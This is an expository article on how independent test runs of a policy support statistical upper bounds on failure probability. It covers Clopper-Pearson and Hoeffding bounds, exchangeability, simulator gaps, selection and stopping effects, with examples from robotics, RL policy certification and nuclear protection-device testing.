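# Independent trajectory samples, product probability measures and safety guarantees for a tested policy

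## How independent runs of a policy support a safety guarantee

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit on how often an automated system will fail. The system may be a robot arm, a driverless car or an AI agent that runs code on its own. Its developer tests it on a task many times, counts the failures, and uses the numbers of runs and failures to calculate a limit that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the system works inside.

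That last property explains much of the method's appeal. Proving that a controller can never enter a dangerous state requires a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, and for large neural networks such a model is often missing or too big to analyse. Sometimes the customer cannot inspect the controller at all. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecom operators that buy control software from several vendors, who may supply it as a sealed program to protect their trade secrets. The operator must then accept or reject the software by feeding in observations and reading off actions.

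The core of the mathematics is the exact limit that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. The limit is proven to hold when the runs do not influence one another and every run, including the future ones that the guarantee is about, follows the same probability distribution. Statisticians call such runs independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

### Policies, trajectories and failures

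A policy π is the rule a system uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far. The rule may involve chance, as when a language model samples its next word. A trajectory τ is the full record of one run. It lists the first state s₀, the action a₀ the policy took there, the next state s₁, and so on to the last state s_T.

Chance enters a run at three points, and Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use the standard symbols for them. The first state comes from a starting distribution μ. The policy takes action a with probability π(a | h), where h is the history of the run up to that moment. The environment then moves from state s to state s′ with transition probability p(s′ | s, a). Multiplying all the factors along a run gives the trajectory distribution:

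P_π(τ) = μ(s₀) · ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with the product running over t = 0, …, T − 1.

In *SPoRt*, the policy depends only on the current state, which is a special case. When states are continuous, the factors are densities and the formula has the same form.

Suppose a delivery robot's corridor is wet in 10% of runs. On a wet floor the policy drives fast with probability 0.2, and a fast robot on a wet floor falls with probability 0.25. In all other cases the robot stays upright. The trajectory "wet, fast, fall" then has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005. Although the subscript in P_π refers only to the policy, this probability also depends on how often the corridor is wet and on the physics that determines how likely a fast robot is to fall there.

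A failure event F is the set of all trajectories that violate the stated safety condition, and the failure probability is q = P_π(F), which for the robot is 0.5%. Testers can define F in different ways. Cloete and colleagues give each trajectory a score that is negative when the run breaks the safety rule. GS and colleagues also count a run as a failure if the policy does not accomplish its task, because otherwise a policy could avoid failure by ending every run immediately. The tester has to fix the definition before looking at the runs, because a definition chosen afterwards could be written to exclude the failures that occurred.

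The formula also shows that the steps of a run are not independent samples, because each action depends on the history and each state depends on the one before. For example, a robot on a wet floor at step 10 is probably still on a wet floor at step 11. In agents built on large language models (LLMs), each step also depends on the earlier context, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives this as a reason why standard sampling theory does not apply to the steps of their traces.

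The remedy is to use each entire run as one sample. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) do this for robots in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They treat a simulator as an elaborate random number generator that returns one number per run, such as 1 for failure and 0 for success, no matter how the steps within the run depend on one another. The resulting bound therefore does not depend on how many joints the robot has or how complicated its dynamics are.

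Counting steps rather than runs as trials can make a policy look much safer than the evidence supports. Three clean runs of a hundred steps each are three trials, and at 95% confidence they support an upper limit of 63% on the probability that a run fails. Three hundred independent clean runs would support a limit of 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns of the same mistake in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

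With the unit fixed, independence has a compact statement. For N runs, the product probability measure P_π^N assigns to any combination of outcomes the product of their separate probabilities:

P_π^N(τ₁ ∈ A₁, …, τ_N ∈ A_N) = P_π(τ₁ ∈ A₁) × … × P_π(τ_N ∈ A_N).

Here A₁, …, A_N are any sets of trajectories. The factors multiply because the runs are independent, and the same P_π appears in every factor because the runs are identically distributed. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet in a simulator. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new sensor and motor noise for each run, and reset the simulator so that nothing carries over. If a deterministic simulator were run three hundred times from the same random seed, it would produce the same trajectory every time, which would count as only one sample.

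### The zero-failure bound

The simplest guarantee applies when no run failed. Let N be the number of runs, ε the limit the developer wants to state, and δ the risk of error the developer accepts.

1. Suppose the policy is worse than the developer hopes, so that its failure probability q is greater than ε.
2. A single run then ends without failure with probability 1 − q.
3. The probability that all N runs end without failure is the product of their N separate probabilities.
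4. Each of those probabilities equals 1 − q, so the product is (1 − q)^N.
5. Since q is greater than ε, (1 − q)^N is smaller than (1 − ε)^N.
6. Setting (1 − ε)^N equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N).

A policy whose failure probability exceeds 1 − δ^(1/N) has a chance below δ of completing N independent runs without a failure. A developer who observes N such runs without a failure can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy's failure probability is at most 1 − δ^(1/N). Cloete and colleagues prove the same result as their first theorem, using the terminology of scenario optimization.

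Line 3 uses the assumption that the runs are independent. If the runs share a hidden cause, the probability of a clean record is not the product of the separate probabilities and can be far larger.

Line 4 assumes that the runs are identically distributed, but a clean record supports the same limit on their average failure probability even if they are only independent. Suppose their failure probabilities differ and have average q̄. The probability that every run succeeds is then at most (1 − q̄)^N, because a product of nonnegative numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. To apply the limit to real use, the developer also needs the next run to come from P_π. The deployed policy must therefore match the test policy, and its surroundings must match those of the test.

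If the delivery robot moves to a building where 30% of the corridors are wet, its failure probability rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, even though the policy is unchanged. Statisticians call a difference between the trajectory distributions in testing and in real use a distribution shift. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which failures happen only in situations that the test almost never produces and real use almost always does. A test with no failures then puts no limit on the failure probability in use. Retraining has a similar effect because a new policy has a new trajectory distribution. Runs of the old policy therefore do not directly support a guarantee for the new one.

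The usual worked case is a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The developer needs the smallest N for which 0.99^N is at most 0.05. Since 0.99^298 is 0.05004, slightly too large, and 0.99^299 is 0.0495, 299 clean runs suffice. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many runs. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, and Kaur gives 299,572 for a limit of one failure in 100,000.

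For small ε, (1 − ε)^N is close to e^(−Nε), which equals 0.05 when Nε is 2.996. The limit is therefore about 3/N, which is easy to work out in one's head. For 299 runs this gives 1.003%, against an exact value of 0.997%. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and a limit of 1% requires 459 clean runs. Doctors know the 3/N formula as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients and advises them to remember it whenever a paper reports a complication rate of zero. Drug regulators also use the rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975 and its origin is unknown.

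The same arithmetic shows that a short test with no failures is weak evidence about rare harms. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur points out that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass such a test with no harmful answers 59% of the time.

### When some runs fail

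A test that allows no failures can reject a good policy. A policy that fails in 0.1% of runs, one tenth of a 1% target, still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. Dropping the failed run, or restarting the count until a clean streak turns up, invalidates the argument in the six lines above. The exact binomial limit, also known as the Clopper-Pearson limit, can be calculated for any number of failures.

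If the runs are i.i.d., the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. A policy with failure probability q produces k or fewer failures in N runs with probability

B(k; N, q) = Σ C(N, i) q^i (1 − q)^(N − i), with the sum running over i = 0, …, k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. After observing k failures, the developer states the largest q for which B(k; N, q) is still at least δ. Any larger failure probability would have made so good a result too unlikely. GS and colleagues compute the same value from a standard function, the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. With k = 0 the sum shrinks to (1 − q)^N, and the zero-failure bound comes back.

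Let q be the true failure probability. The stated limit is wrong if it falls below q. This happens only when the observed number of failures, k, is so small that a policy with failure probability q would produce k or fewer failures with probability less than δ. Let k* be the largest such k. The limit is therefore wrong only if the test yields k* or fewer failures, which has probability less than δ by the choice of k*.

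With 299 runs, the upper limit on the failure probability at 95% confidence is 1.00% if there are no failures, 1.58% if there is one and 2.09% if there are two. A developer who wants to claim 1% and allow for one failure has to plan 473 runs from the outset, or 628 to allow for two. The extra runs keep a good policy from being rejected because of a single chance failure.

The textbook interval, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate, gives an upper limit of exactly zero when no failures are observed, because the estimated standard error is also zero. GS and colleagues reject it for this kind of work because such approximations cover the true value too rarely when it is near 0 or 1. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the exact Clopper-Pearson interval also has a weakness. When sampling finds no harmful output,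 its lower limit is zero, so a user learns nothing about the minimum size of the risk.

Hoeffding's inequality is a looser alternative that covers more kinds of data. For pass/fail runs it states that, at confidence 1 − δ,

q ≤ k/N + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses a Hoeffding limit for audited runs of LLM agents and treats it as interchangeable with the Clopper-Pearson limit. Both are valid, but Hoeffding's is much looser when failures are rare. After 299 clean runs it is 7.1%, seven times the Clopper-Pearson limit, and bringing it down to 1% would take 14,979 clean runs. The gap widens as the number of clean runs N grows, because Hoeffding's limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and the Clopper-Pearson limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

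Hoeffding's inequality is useful when the outcome is a graded score. For any quantity that always lies between a and b, multiplying the square-root term by b − a gives a bound on its average, and GS and colleagues use this version to get a lower bound on the expected reward of a policy. The proof uses independence at the same step as before, to split the expectation of a product into a product of expectations, one for each run.

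Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, dispute one derivation of these limits. Vincent and colleagues link their failure bound to conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set an error limit for the next case. They claim that for pass/fail data a version of this method reduces to Clopper-Pearson. Coppola and Mazo refute this claim with a counterexample that uses only two test runs. Their objection doesn't change the numerical limits, because the formula that Vincent and colleagues give for the failure probability is still the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which has a classical proof.

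### Two layers of probability

A sentence such as "the failure probability is at most 1%, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities about two different things. Writing U for the limit that the developer computes from the test runs, the full statement is

P_π^N { P_π(F) ≤ U(τ₁, …, τ_N) } ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability, P_π(F), is the chance that the next run fails. The outer probability, P_π^N, is taken over the N test runs. If the developer repeated the test many times, each time with N new runs, the computed limit would be correct in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions.

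Only U varies from one repetition to the next. The failure probability q is fixed but unknown, and Coppola and Mazo attribute the error they criticise to overlooking this. For a given policy, the statement "q is at most 1%" is either true or false. The 95% describes the procedure a developer uses to arrive at that statement.

GS and colleagues give each layer its own setting. The confidence level controls the risk that an unrepresentative sample misleads the tester. The reliability threshold is the most failure the buyer will accept, and the policy passes only if the computed limit is below it. More test runs let a buyer ask for higher confidence, but they don't make the policy more reliable.

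95% confidence means that a policy that is not safe has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a policy that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose 1,000 vendors each submit a policy that fails in 1.1% of runs, and a laboratory certifies every policy that completes 299 runs without a failure as failing at most 1% of the time. About 37 policies will pass, and all of their certificates will be false. The procedure still meets its 95% confidence level, because fewer than 5% of the bad policies passed.

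How much a clean record should change someone's belief depends on what they believed before and which alternatives they are comparing. Kaur uses likelihoods to compare harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one, so a reader who was undecided between the two beforehand should still be close to undecided.

### Independent runs and exchangeable runs

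Many test records look i.i.d. but satisfy only a weaker condition, exchangeability. Runs are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that exchangeable observations are always identically distributed but may depend on each other. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws from a finite list without replacement. Mixtures of exchangeable distributions are also exchangeable, and these mixtures create the danger for safety testing.

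Suppose a company has two versions of a model. Version A never fails, and version B fails in 2% of runs. A coin toss decides which version the test team receives, and all 300 test runs use that version. Averaged over the coin toss, the failure probability is 1%. The team can't detect this arrangement from the order of the runs, because the runs are interchangeable.

If the 300 runs were independent, each with a 1% chance of failure, the probability of a clean record would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. In the actual arrangement, the test team gets version A half the time, and version A always produces a clean record. Otherwise the team gets version B, which produces a clean record with probability 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. The total probability of a clean record is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.0023, or about 50.1%, which is roughly ten times the 4.9% used in the zero-failure bound.

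In symbols, the joint distribution of the runs is

½ P_A^N + ½ P_B^N,

a mixture of two product measures. Each part is unchanged by reordering, so the mixture is exchangeable. It is not itself a product measure, as two runs are enough to show. The probability that both fail is ½ × 0.02², or 0.0002, while independent runs with a 1% failure rate would both fail with probability 0.0001. A first failure reveals that the team has version B and so doubles the chance of a second.

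The correlation between any two runs here is only about 0.01, too small for a tester to notice by looking at pairs, but over 300 runs it is enough to invalidate the guarantee. Because the power function is convex, the average of (1 − q)^N over any mixture of failure rates is at least as large as (1 − q̄)^N, where q̄ is the average rate. Mixing can therefore only make clean records more common than the bound allows. Kaur notes that runs clustered around a few repeated tasks cause errors in the same direction.

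Sampling without replacement has the opposite effect. If a policy fails in 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the tester draws 300 different ones at random, the probability of seeing no failures is 4.7%, slightly less than the 4.9% for independent draws. The i.i.d. formula is therefore slightly too cautious here, although it can seriously overstate safety for other exchangeable samples.

Whether the two-version record misleads depends on the claim. From 300 clean runs, the developer computes a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.994% on the failure probability. If customers receive the tested version, the claim is sound, because the runs are i.i.d. given the version, and version B would have produced a clean record only 0.2% of the time. If a new coin toss decides each customer's version, the true failure probability for a new customer is 1%, so the stated limit is too low. The developer will state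 this limit in 50.1% of test campaigns, so the actual confidence is just under 50% rather than the advertised 95%.

Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of two-valued outcomes is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the result in 1955 to much more general outcomes. So a tester who is sure only that the runs are exchangeable, and that they could continue indefinitely, is in the same position as the team with the unknown version, except that the number of possible versions may be unlimited.

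Exchangeability supports a guarantee with a single layer. If N test runs and the next run are jointly exchangeable, the probability that the first N runs are clean and the next one fails is at most 1/(N + 1), because a lone failure among N + 1 runs is equally likely to fall in any position. This probability averages over both the test data and the next run. The statement with two layers requires more, because the observed frequencies have to settle near the true ones as N grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that exchangeability alone does not ensure this. With the two versions, the observed failure rate settles at 0 or 2%, not at the average of 1%.

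Published work does not always distinguish independence from exchangeability. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) states a lemma with both layers of probability and calls the outer one a product probability measure, but the lemma assumes only that the data are exchangeable. A product measure implies independence, so this assumption is too weak for the conclusion. The lemma is safe to use in the paper's algorithm because the data there are i.i.d. runs under one fixed policy.

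The company with two versions can fix the test in two ways. It can freeze one version, test it and ship only that version, which makes P_A^N or P_B^N the right measure. If customers will receive versions at random, it can instead toss the coin again before each of the 300 runs. The runs are then independent draws from the average of the two trajectory distributions, and the chance of a clean record drops back to 4.9%.

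## Certifying a simulated robot from repeated runs

Independent runs are easiest to get in a simulator, where the tester controls everything that could carry over from one run to the next. Vincent and colleagues designed their guarantees for this setting, and they run a fixed policy many times in the physics simulator MuJoCo. All their results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the simulator exactly reproduces the random behaviour of the real robot, including the engineer's uncertainty about its starting position and about quantities such as friction. The second is that the runs are i.i.d., meaning that no run affects another and the conditions stay the same throughout.

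A tester can guarantee the second assumption by fully resetting the simulator and drawing new random numbers for every run. The first assumption concerns the real world, so the tester cannot check it with any number of simulated runs. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that simulation always differs somewhat from reality. They also allow the "simulator" to be a physical robot that repeats the task. The physics is then correct, but the tester has to work much harder to keep the runs independent.

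### Limits on failures and on costs

For pass/fail runs, the bound is the exact binomial limit. Many robot tasks also have a graded outcome, such as the energy used or the final distance from a goal, which Vincent and colleagues call the cost of the run. They bound the τ quantile of this cost, known in finance as value-at-risk. For τ = 0.7, this is the smallest cost that at least 70% of runs do not exceed.

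1. Run the policy n times and sort the costs from smallest to largest.
2. Each run has a probability of at most τ of costing less than the true quantile.
3. The kth smallest cost lies below the true quantile only if at least k of the runs do.
4. Choose the smallest k for which a binomial count, with n trials and probability τ, is below k with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. State the kth smallest cost as the upper limit. It is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

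With 100 runs, a 70% quantile and 80% confidence, k is 75, so the limit is the 75th smallest cost. No assumption about the shape of the cost distribution is needed, but a 99% quantile at 95% confidence requires at least 299 runs. With 299 runs, the limit is the largest cost observed. A zero-failure bound of 1% requires the same minimum because both calculations solve 0.99^n ≤ 0.05.

The average cost is harder to bound, since one run in a million might have an enormous cost that the sample misses. Vincent and colleagues therefore require a known maximum cost. With 100 runs at 80% confidence, their formula in effect replaces the nine lowest-cost runs with runs at the maximum cost. They bound the average over the worst runs similarly.

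The experiments tested the four bounds on three simulated robots, Half Cheetah, Ant and Swimmer. They computed each bound from 100 runs at 80% confidence, repeated this 1,000 times with new runs, and compared the results with a reference value from 10,000 simulations. All four bounds were correct at least 80% of the time. The bounds on the quantile and the failure probability were close to the true values, while the two bounds on averages were rather loose.

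These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they could not test the first assumption, because the reference values came from the same simulator. The simulated physics was deterministic, so only the starting state was random. With the default starting noise, the Ant never left its permitted height range, so the researchers tripled the noise to produce some failures. The failure probability they bounded therefore depends on the noise level as well as on the policy.

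### The acceptance test

A buyer usually wants a decision on whether to accept a policy. The test accepts the policy if the upper limit on its failure probability is at most a threshold C. The tester sets the highest tolerable rate of false acceptance in advance by choosing δ.

The experiment on this test required the Ant's body to stay between two heights for the whole run with a probability of at least 70%. Each test used ten runs and capped the false-acceptance rate at 20%, which meant accepting a policy that failed at most once. Vincent and colleagues made 20 policies from random control signals, tested each one 1,000 times, and estimated its true success rate from 1,000 simulations. The acceptance rates matched the binomial prediction, and no policy that missed the 70% requirement passed more than 20% of its tests.

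Ten runs are enough to control false acceptance, but they reject many good policies. The binomial formula gives these chances of passing:

| True failure probability | Passes with 10 runs | Passes with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the threshold) | 15% | 16% |
| 20% | 38% | 91% |
| 10% | 74% | over 99.9% |

A developer may also want to bound the cost of a policy that has passed. Vincent and colleagues use a second set of runs for this, which keeps the cost estimate separate from the decision to accept the policy.

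### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose a developer simulates the delivery robot with the original 10% of corridors wet but uses it in the building where 30% are wet, so the robot fails in 0.5% of simulated runs and 1.5% of real ones. If the developer simulates 299 runs, there is a 22% chance that none of them fail. The developer would then state an upper limit of 1.00% on the failure rate, which is too low for the real building. If at least one run fails, the limit is at least 1.58%, which is correct. The developer therefore has a 78% chance of stating a correct limit, instead of the intended 95% or more.

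Running the simulator more times makes this worse. After 2,995 runs, the stated limit would typically be around 0.8% and would almost never reach the true 1.5%. Vincent and colleagues point out that a more precise bound is more sensitive to a shift in the distribution.

The developer can account for differences between simulation and reality with an allowance, α. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the developer can add α to the upper limit on the simulated probability and keep the same confidence. With an allowance of one percentage point, 299 simulated runs without a failure support a limit of 2.0% on the real failure probability. More runs can reduce only the part of this limit that comes from sampling, so the limit can never fall below α.

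For costs, the allowance α is added to the quantile level. With α = 5 percentage points, bounding the real 70% quantile requires the simulated 75% quantile, which moves the limit from the 75th to the 80th smallest of 100 costs. With α = 1 percentage point, this method cannot bound the real 99% quantile, because it would need the simulated 100% quantile.

To test the allowance, Vincent and colleagues varied the Ant's starting noise but still computed limits from the original simulator. They tried allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. Whenever the actual gap was within the allowance, the limit kept its stated confidence. They give no procedure for choosing the allowance for a real robot, and say only that the choice depends on the problem and may be difficult.

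The most direct evidence for α comes from running the same policy on the robot and in the simulator under matched conditions. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues use such pairs in a method called SureSim. They draw many environments at random from the conditions of interest and simulate all of them, then run real trials in a random subset. They use the average difference between real and simulated scores in the subset to correct the simulated average. This gives a confidence interval for real performance that is valid however poor the simulator is. In their tests on robot arms, the method needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials for similar precision. They also describe a case in which the simulator was so inaccurate that the method did not reduce the number of hardware trials needed.

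Pairs can also supply a value of α. The real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most the probability that the robot fails where its simulated twin succeeds. If 60 independent pairs contain no such case, α is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. Reducing α to 1% takes 299 such pairs, but 299 real runs without a failure would limit the real failure probability to 1% at the same confidence, without any simulator. Simulation therefore saves little hardware testing when failures are rare. It is more useful when failures are common and the simulator predicts which runs will fail.

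An α obtained in this way has its own 5% risk of error, which the developer must add to the risk in the simulated bound. This α also applies only to the policy and the range of conditions in the paired trials. A retrained policy may react differently to the simulator's inaccurate lighting or friction.

In CORE-RL, their procedure for testing sealed policies, GS and colleagues add disturbances to the simulator and map the conditions under which a policy still passes, rather than estimating the gap. A typical grid has nine combinations of sensor noise and motor noise, with 10,000 episodes for each combination and a full random reset before each episode. A policy passes at a given combination if the upper confidence limit on its failure probability is at most 5%. The confidence is 90% for the whole grid, so each separate limit needs a confidence level above 90%. The simplest way to set that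 level is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% risk of error equally among the combinations.

Without added noise, only two of twelve policies passed. One policy for driving a simulated car to a goal failed in 4.60% of its episodes. At an ordinary 90% confidence level, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been about 4.9%, low enough to pass narrowly. The correction raised the limit to 5.1%, so the policy did not pass.

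One of the two policies that passed steers a simulated point robot to a goal. Its failure rate was 2.9% without noise and 3.0% with the highest level of motor noise. When GS and colleagues added sensor noise at the same level, the rate rose to 68%. A buyer can conclude that the policy depends on accurate sensors, but would need measurements on the real equipment to know whether its sensors are accurate enough.

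### Choosing the best of several policies

Developers usually train several policies, compute a limit for each and choose the one with the lowest limit. This choice can invalidate the guarantee even if every set of runs is i.i.d. and the simulator is perfect.

Vincent and colleagues use 100 identical policies to explain why choosing the policy with the lowest limit makes that limit less likely to be correct. Each policy gets its own set of runs, so the limits differ only by chance, and the lowest comes from the luckiest set. Because the policies are identical, the lowest limit is correct only if all 100 are. If each limit is correct with probability exactly 1 − δ, the lowest of m limits is correct with probability (1 − δ)^m, which is 0.6% for 100 policies at 95% confidence.

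The same thing happens with zero-failure tests. Among 100 policies that each fail in 1.1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 299 runs without failure is about 98%. A developer who tests all 100 and reports only a policy with no failures will almost certainly get a false certificate that its failure rate is at most 1%.

The loss is smaller when the policies really differ. If one policy's costs always lie below those of all the others, it wins whatever the luck of the draw, and its limit keeps the full 1 − δ confidence. Since the tester does not know how different the policies are, Vincent and colleagues correct for the worst case. They compute each limit with an error risk of

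δ̄ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m).

The chosen limit is then correct with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 policies and an overall confidence of 95%, each limit needs a confidence of 99.95%. A clean record must then contain 754 runs, rather than the usual 299, to support a limit of 1%. The formula applies only if each policy has its own independent runs. If all the policies face the same sampled environments, the tester should use δ/m, which is slightly stricter.

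They demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain density and friction. They ran each of 20 candidate plans 30 times and sought an upper limit on the 70% quantile of the cost at 80% confidence. Over 500 repeats of the whole selection, the chosen limit was correct less than 80% of the time without the correction, but met the target with it. In this setting, the correction uses the 27th smallest of the 30 costs as the limit instead of the 24th.

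Another solution is to choose or adjust the policy using one set of runs, freeze it, and certify it with a new set. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, do this for a car overtaking another vehicle in a simulator. A safety filter switches from the ordinary controller to a backup policy when a learned safety estimate falls too low. Because the estimate can be too optimistic, they subtract a margin from it, which they set using conformal prediction.

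The runs used to set this margin came from an earlier filter without one. Adding the margin makes the car switch to the backup policy sooner, so it encounters different states, and the earlier runs no longer represent the system. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this shift and suspect it caused some of the failures they saw. With one large-margin filter, the car broke the safety rules in 22% of trials, perhaps because the backup policy took over in situations unlike those in its training. Their second stage therefore runs the finished, switched policy from new i.i.d. starting states and counts the violations.

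The paper expresses its result as a Beta distribution for the probability that the system stays safe. The distribution's lower quantiles are the exact binomial limits, so the numbers are usable. But a frozen policy has a fixed safety probability, so the curve should be read as a set of limits at different confidence levels.

The reported trials show how much choosing among filters can affect a safety limit based on a small sample. The best of five single filters had one violation in 50 trials, which would support an upper limit of 9.1% on the probability of a violation, at 95% confidence, if it had been the only filter tested. Correcting for the choice among five raises the limit to about 12.5%. A filter that combined all five models had two violations in 50 trials, which supports a limit of 12.1%. Both limits are still far below the ordinary controller's observed violation rate of 46%.

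### Stopping when the record looks good

A developer can also invalidate a sound test by using the results to decide when to stop. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) advise testers to write down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. They give two examples of violating the i.i.d. assumption, which are stopping after enough favourable outcomes and operating a robot through sunset, so that the lighting changes between runs.

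A developer who wants an upper limit below 1% on the failure probability, at 95% confidence, might plan to stop after 299 runs if there are no failures, continue to 473 if there is one, and continue to 628 if there is a second. Each of these numbers is correct for a test with a fixed length. But a policy that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first check, a further 2.6% at the second and 1.8% at the third, so the total risk of a false certificate is 9.3%. With no limit on the number of checks, such a policy would eventually pass with probability 1.

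Some common software settings have a similar weakness. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, describes a tool for evaluating agents in any simulator that uses the popular Gymnasium interface. A user can fix the number of runs or let the tool continue until the confidence interval is narrow enough. One standard method for the second option stops as soon as a textbook interval reaches the required width. Gros and colleagues warn that the method's real confidence may be much lower than stated, because the proof holds only as the required width shrinks towards zero. For pass/fail results and bounded scores, the tool also offers methods that keep their stated confidence, though they usually need more runs.

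Sequential tests fix the problem by dividing the permitted risk of error among all the times at which the test might stop. In the simplest version, the developer plans three looks at the results and gives each a third of the 5%. The first look then requires 408 clean runs instead of 299. Confidence sequences give a limit that is valid at every run simultaneously, so the developer may stop at any time for any reason.

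Robotics researchers have used sequential tests mainly to decide which of two policies is better. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, fix the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the evaluator checks which precomputed region the two success counts fall in, and either declares a winner or continues. If the policies are too close to separate, the test ends without declaring a winner. The regions keep the total risk of declaring a false winner within the chosen error rate for every possible pair of success rates. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier ones.

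Two studies extend this work. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies sequential comparison to scores that give partial credit for an unfinished task, and reports needing 25–35% fewer evaluations. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks many policies at once. It is more efficient than a Bonferroni correction because it moves the permitted risk of error between comparisons as the test proceeds. None of the three methods certifies safety, since the better of two policies may still fail far too often.

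### Trial counts on real robots

Hardware tests usually use far fewer trials than the simulated tests. Badithela and colleagues report that research studies typically use 20 to 40. In *Physical AI*, an October survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate that 20 trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the failure probability, and 50 give 5.8%. They also calculate that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power.

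Even these figures assume independence, which is harder to arrange with a physical robot than in a simulator. Gao and colleagues note that trials may be correlated because they share an operator, a setup or a period of continuous operation. They recommend using whole tasks, runs or sites as the units when estimating uncertainty. Retries can also make attempts dependent. In *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark of 40 robot tasks with up to three attempts each, 34 tasks return to their initial state after a failure. In the other six, the robot continues from the scene it has already disturbed, so its second attempt depends on its first. A tester can still treat the whole sequence of attempts as one trajectory and count it once.

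Automation can supply many more trials. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system in which a robot arm tests policies with little supervision. One station ran about 850 episodes of drawer opening and similar tasks in 24 hours, with three human interventions. If 850 episodes were i.i.d. and without failures, they would support an upper limit of 0.35% on the failure probability. But a learned policy resets the scene between episodes, which influences where each new episode begins. A learned classifier scores the outcomes and can mistake a failure for a success. The 0.35% limit would therefore apply only to starting positions like those the reset policy produces, and only to failures that the classifier can detect.

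## Testing protection devices for nuclear power stations

A protection device in a nuclear power station rarely has to act, but it must respond correctly when a dangerous condition arises, such as excess steam pressure or an overloaded motor. Engineers call each such occasion a demand and measure the device's reliability by its probability of failure on demand. In the terms used so far, the policy is the device's program and settings, and a trajectory is one demand and the device's response.

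A physical device stores readings, timers and error flags, and anything left over from one test can influence the next. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy, the operator of Britain's nuclear power stations, deals with this in statistical testing. Engineers draw demands at random from a model of expected use. Earlier tests must not influence later ones, and a checker, known as an oracle, must detect every failure. The numbers of tests and failures then give an upper limit on the probability of failure on demand. EDF also tests devices on difficult scenarios that its engineers pick by hand. Those tests can find faults, but they give no numerical limit because they are not random draws from expected use.

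### Modelling expected use

The model of expected use, or operational profile, gives the probability of each kind of demand. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, warn that a separate distribution for each input is not enough. Their example is a hospital database in which 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant. A generator that drew sex and pregnancy independently would make 4.5% of its test patients pregnant men.

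A simulated plant avoids this mistake if its physics is right, because it produces all the inputs together. EDF used one to test a new controller for a steam pressure relief valve. The simulation varied the volume of the steam mains, the starting pressure and how the pressure rose and fell. The oracle compared the new controller's behaviour with that of a model controller and of the obsolete one it was replacing. Recordings from a real plant are more realistic, but there are seldom enough of them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a plant with ten emergency shutdowns in its history supplies only ten realistic tests of a shutdown system.

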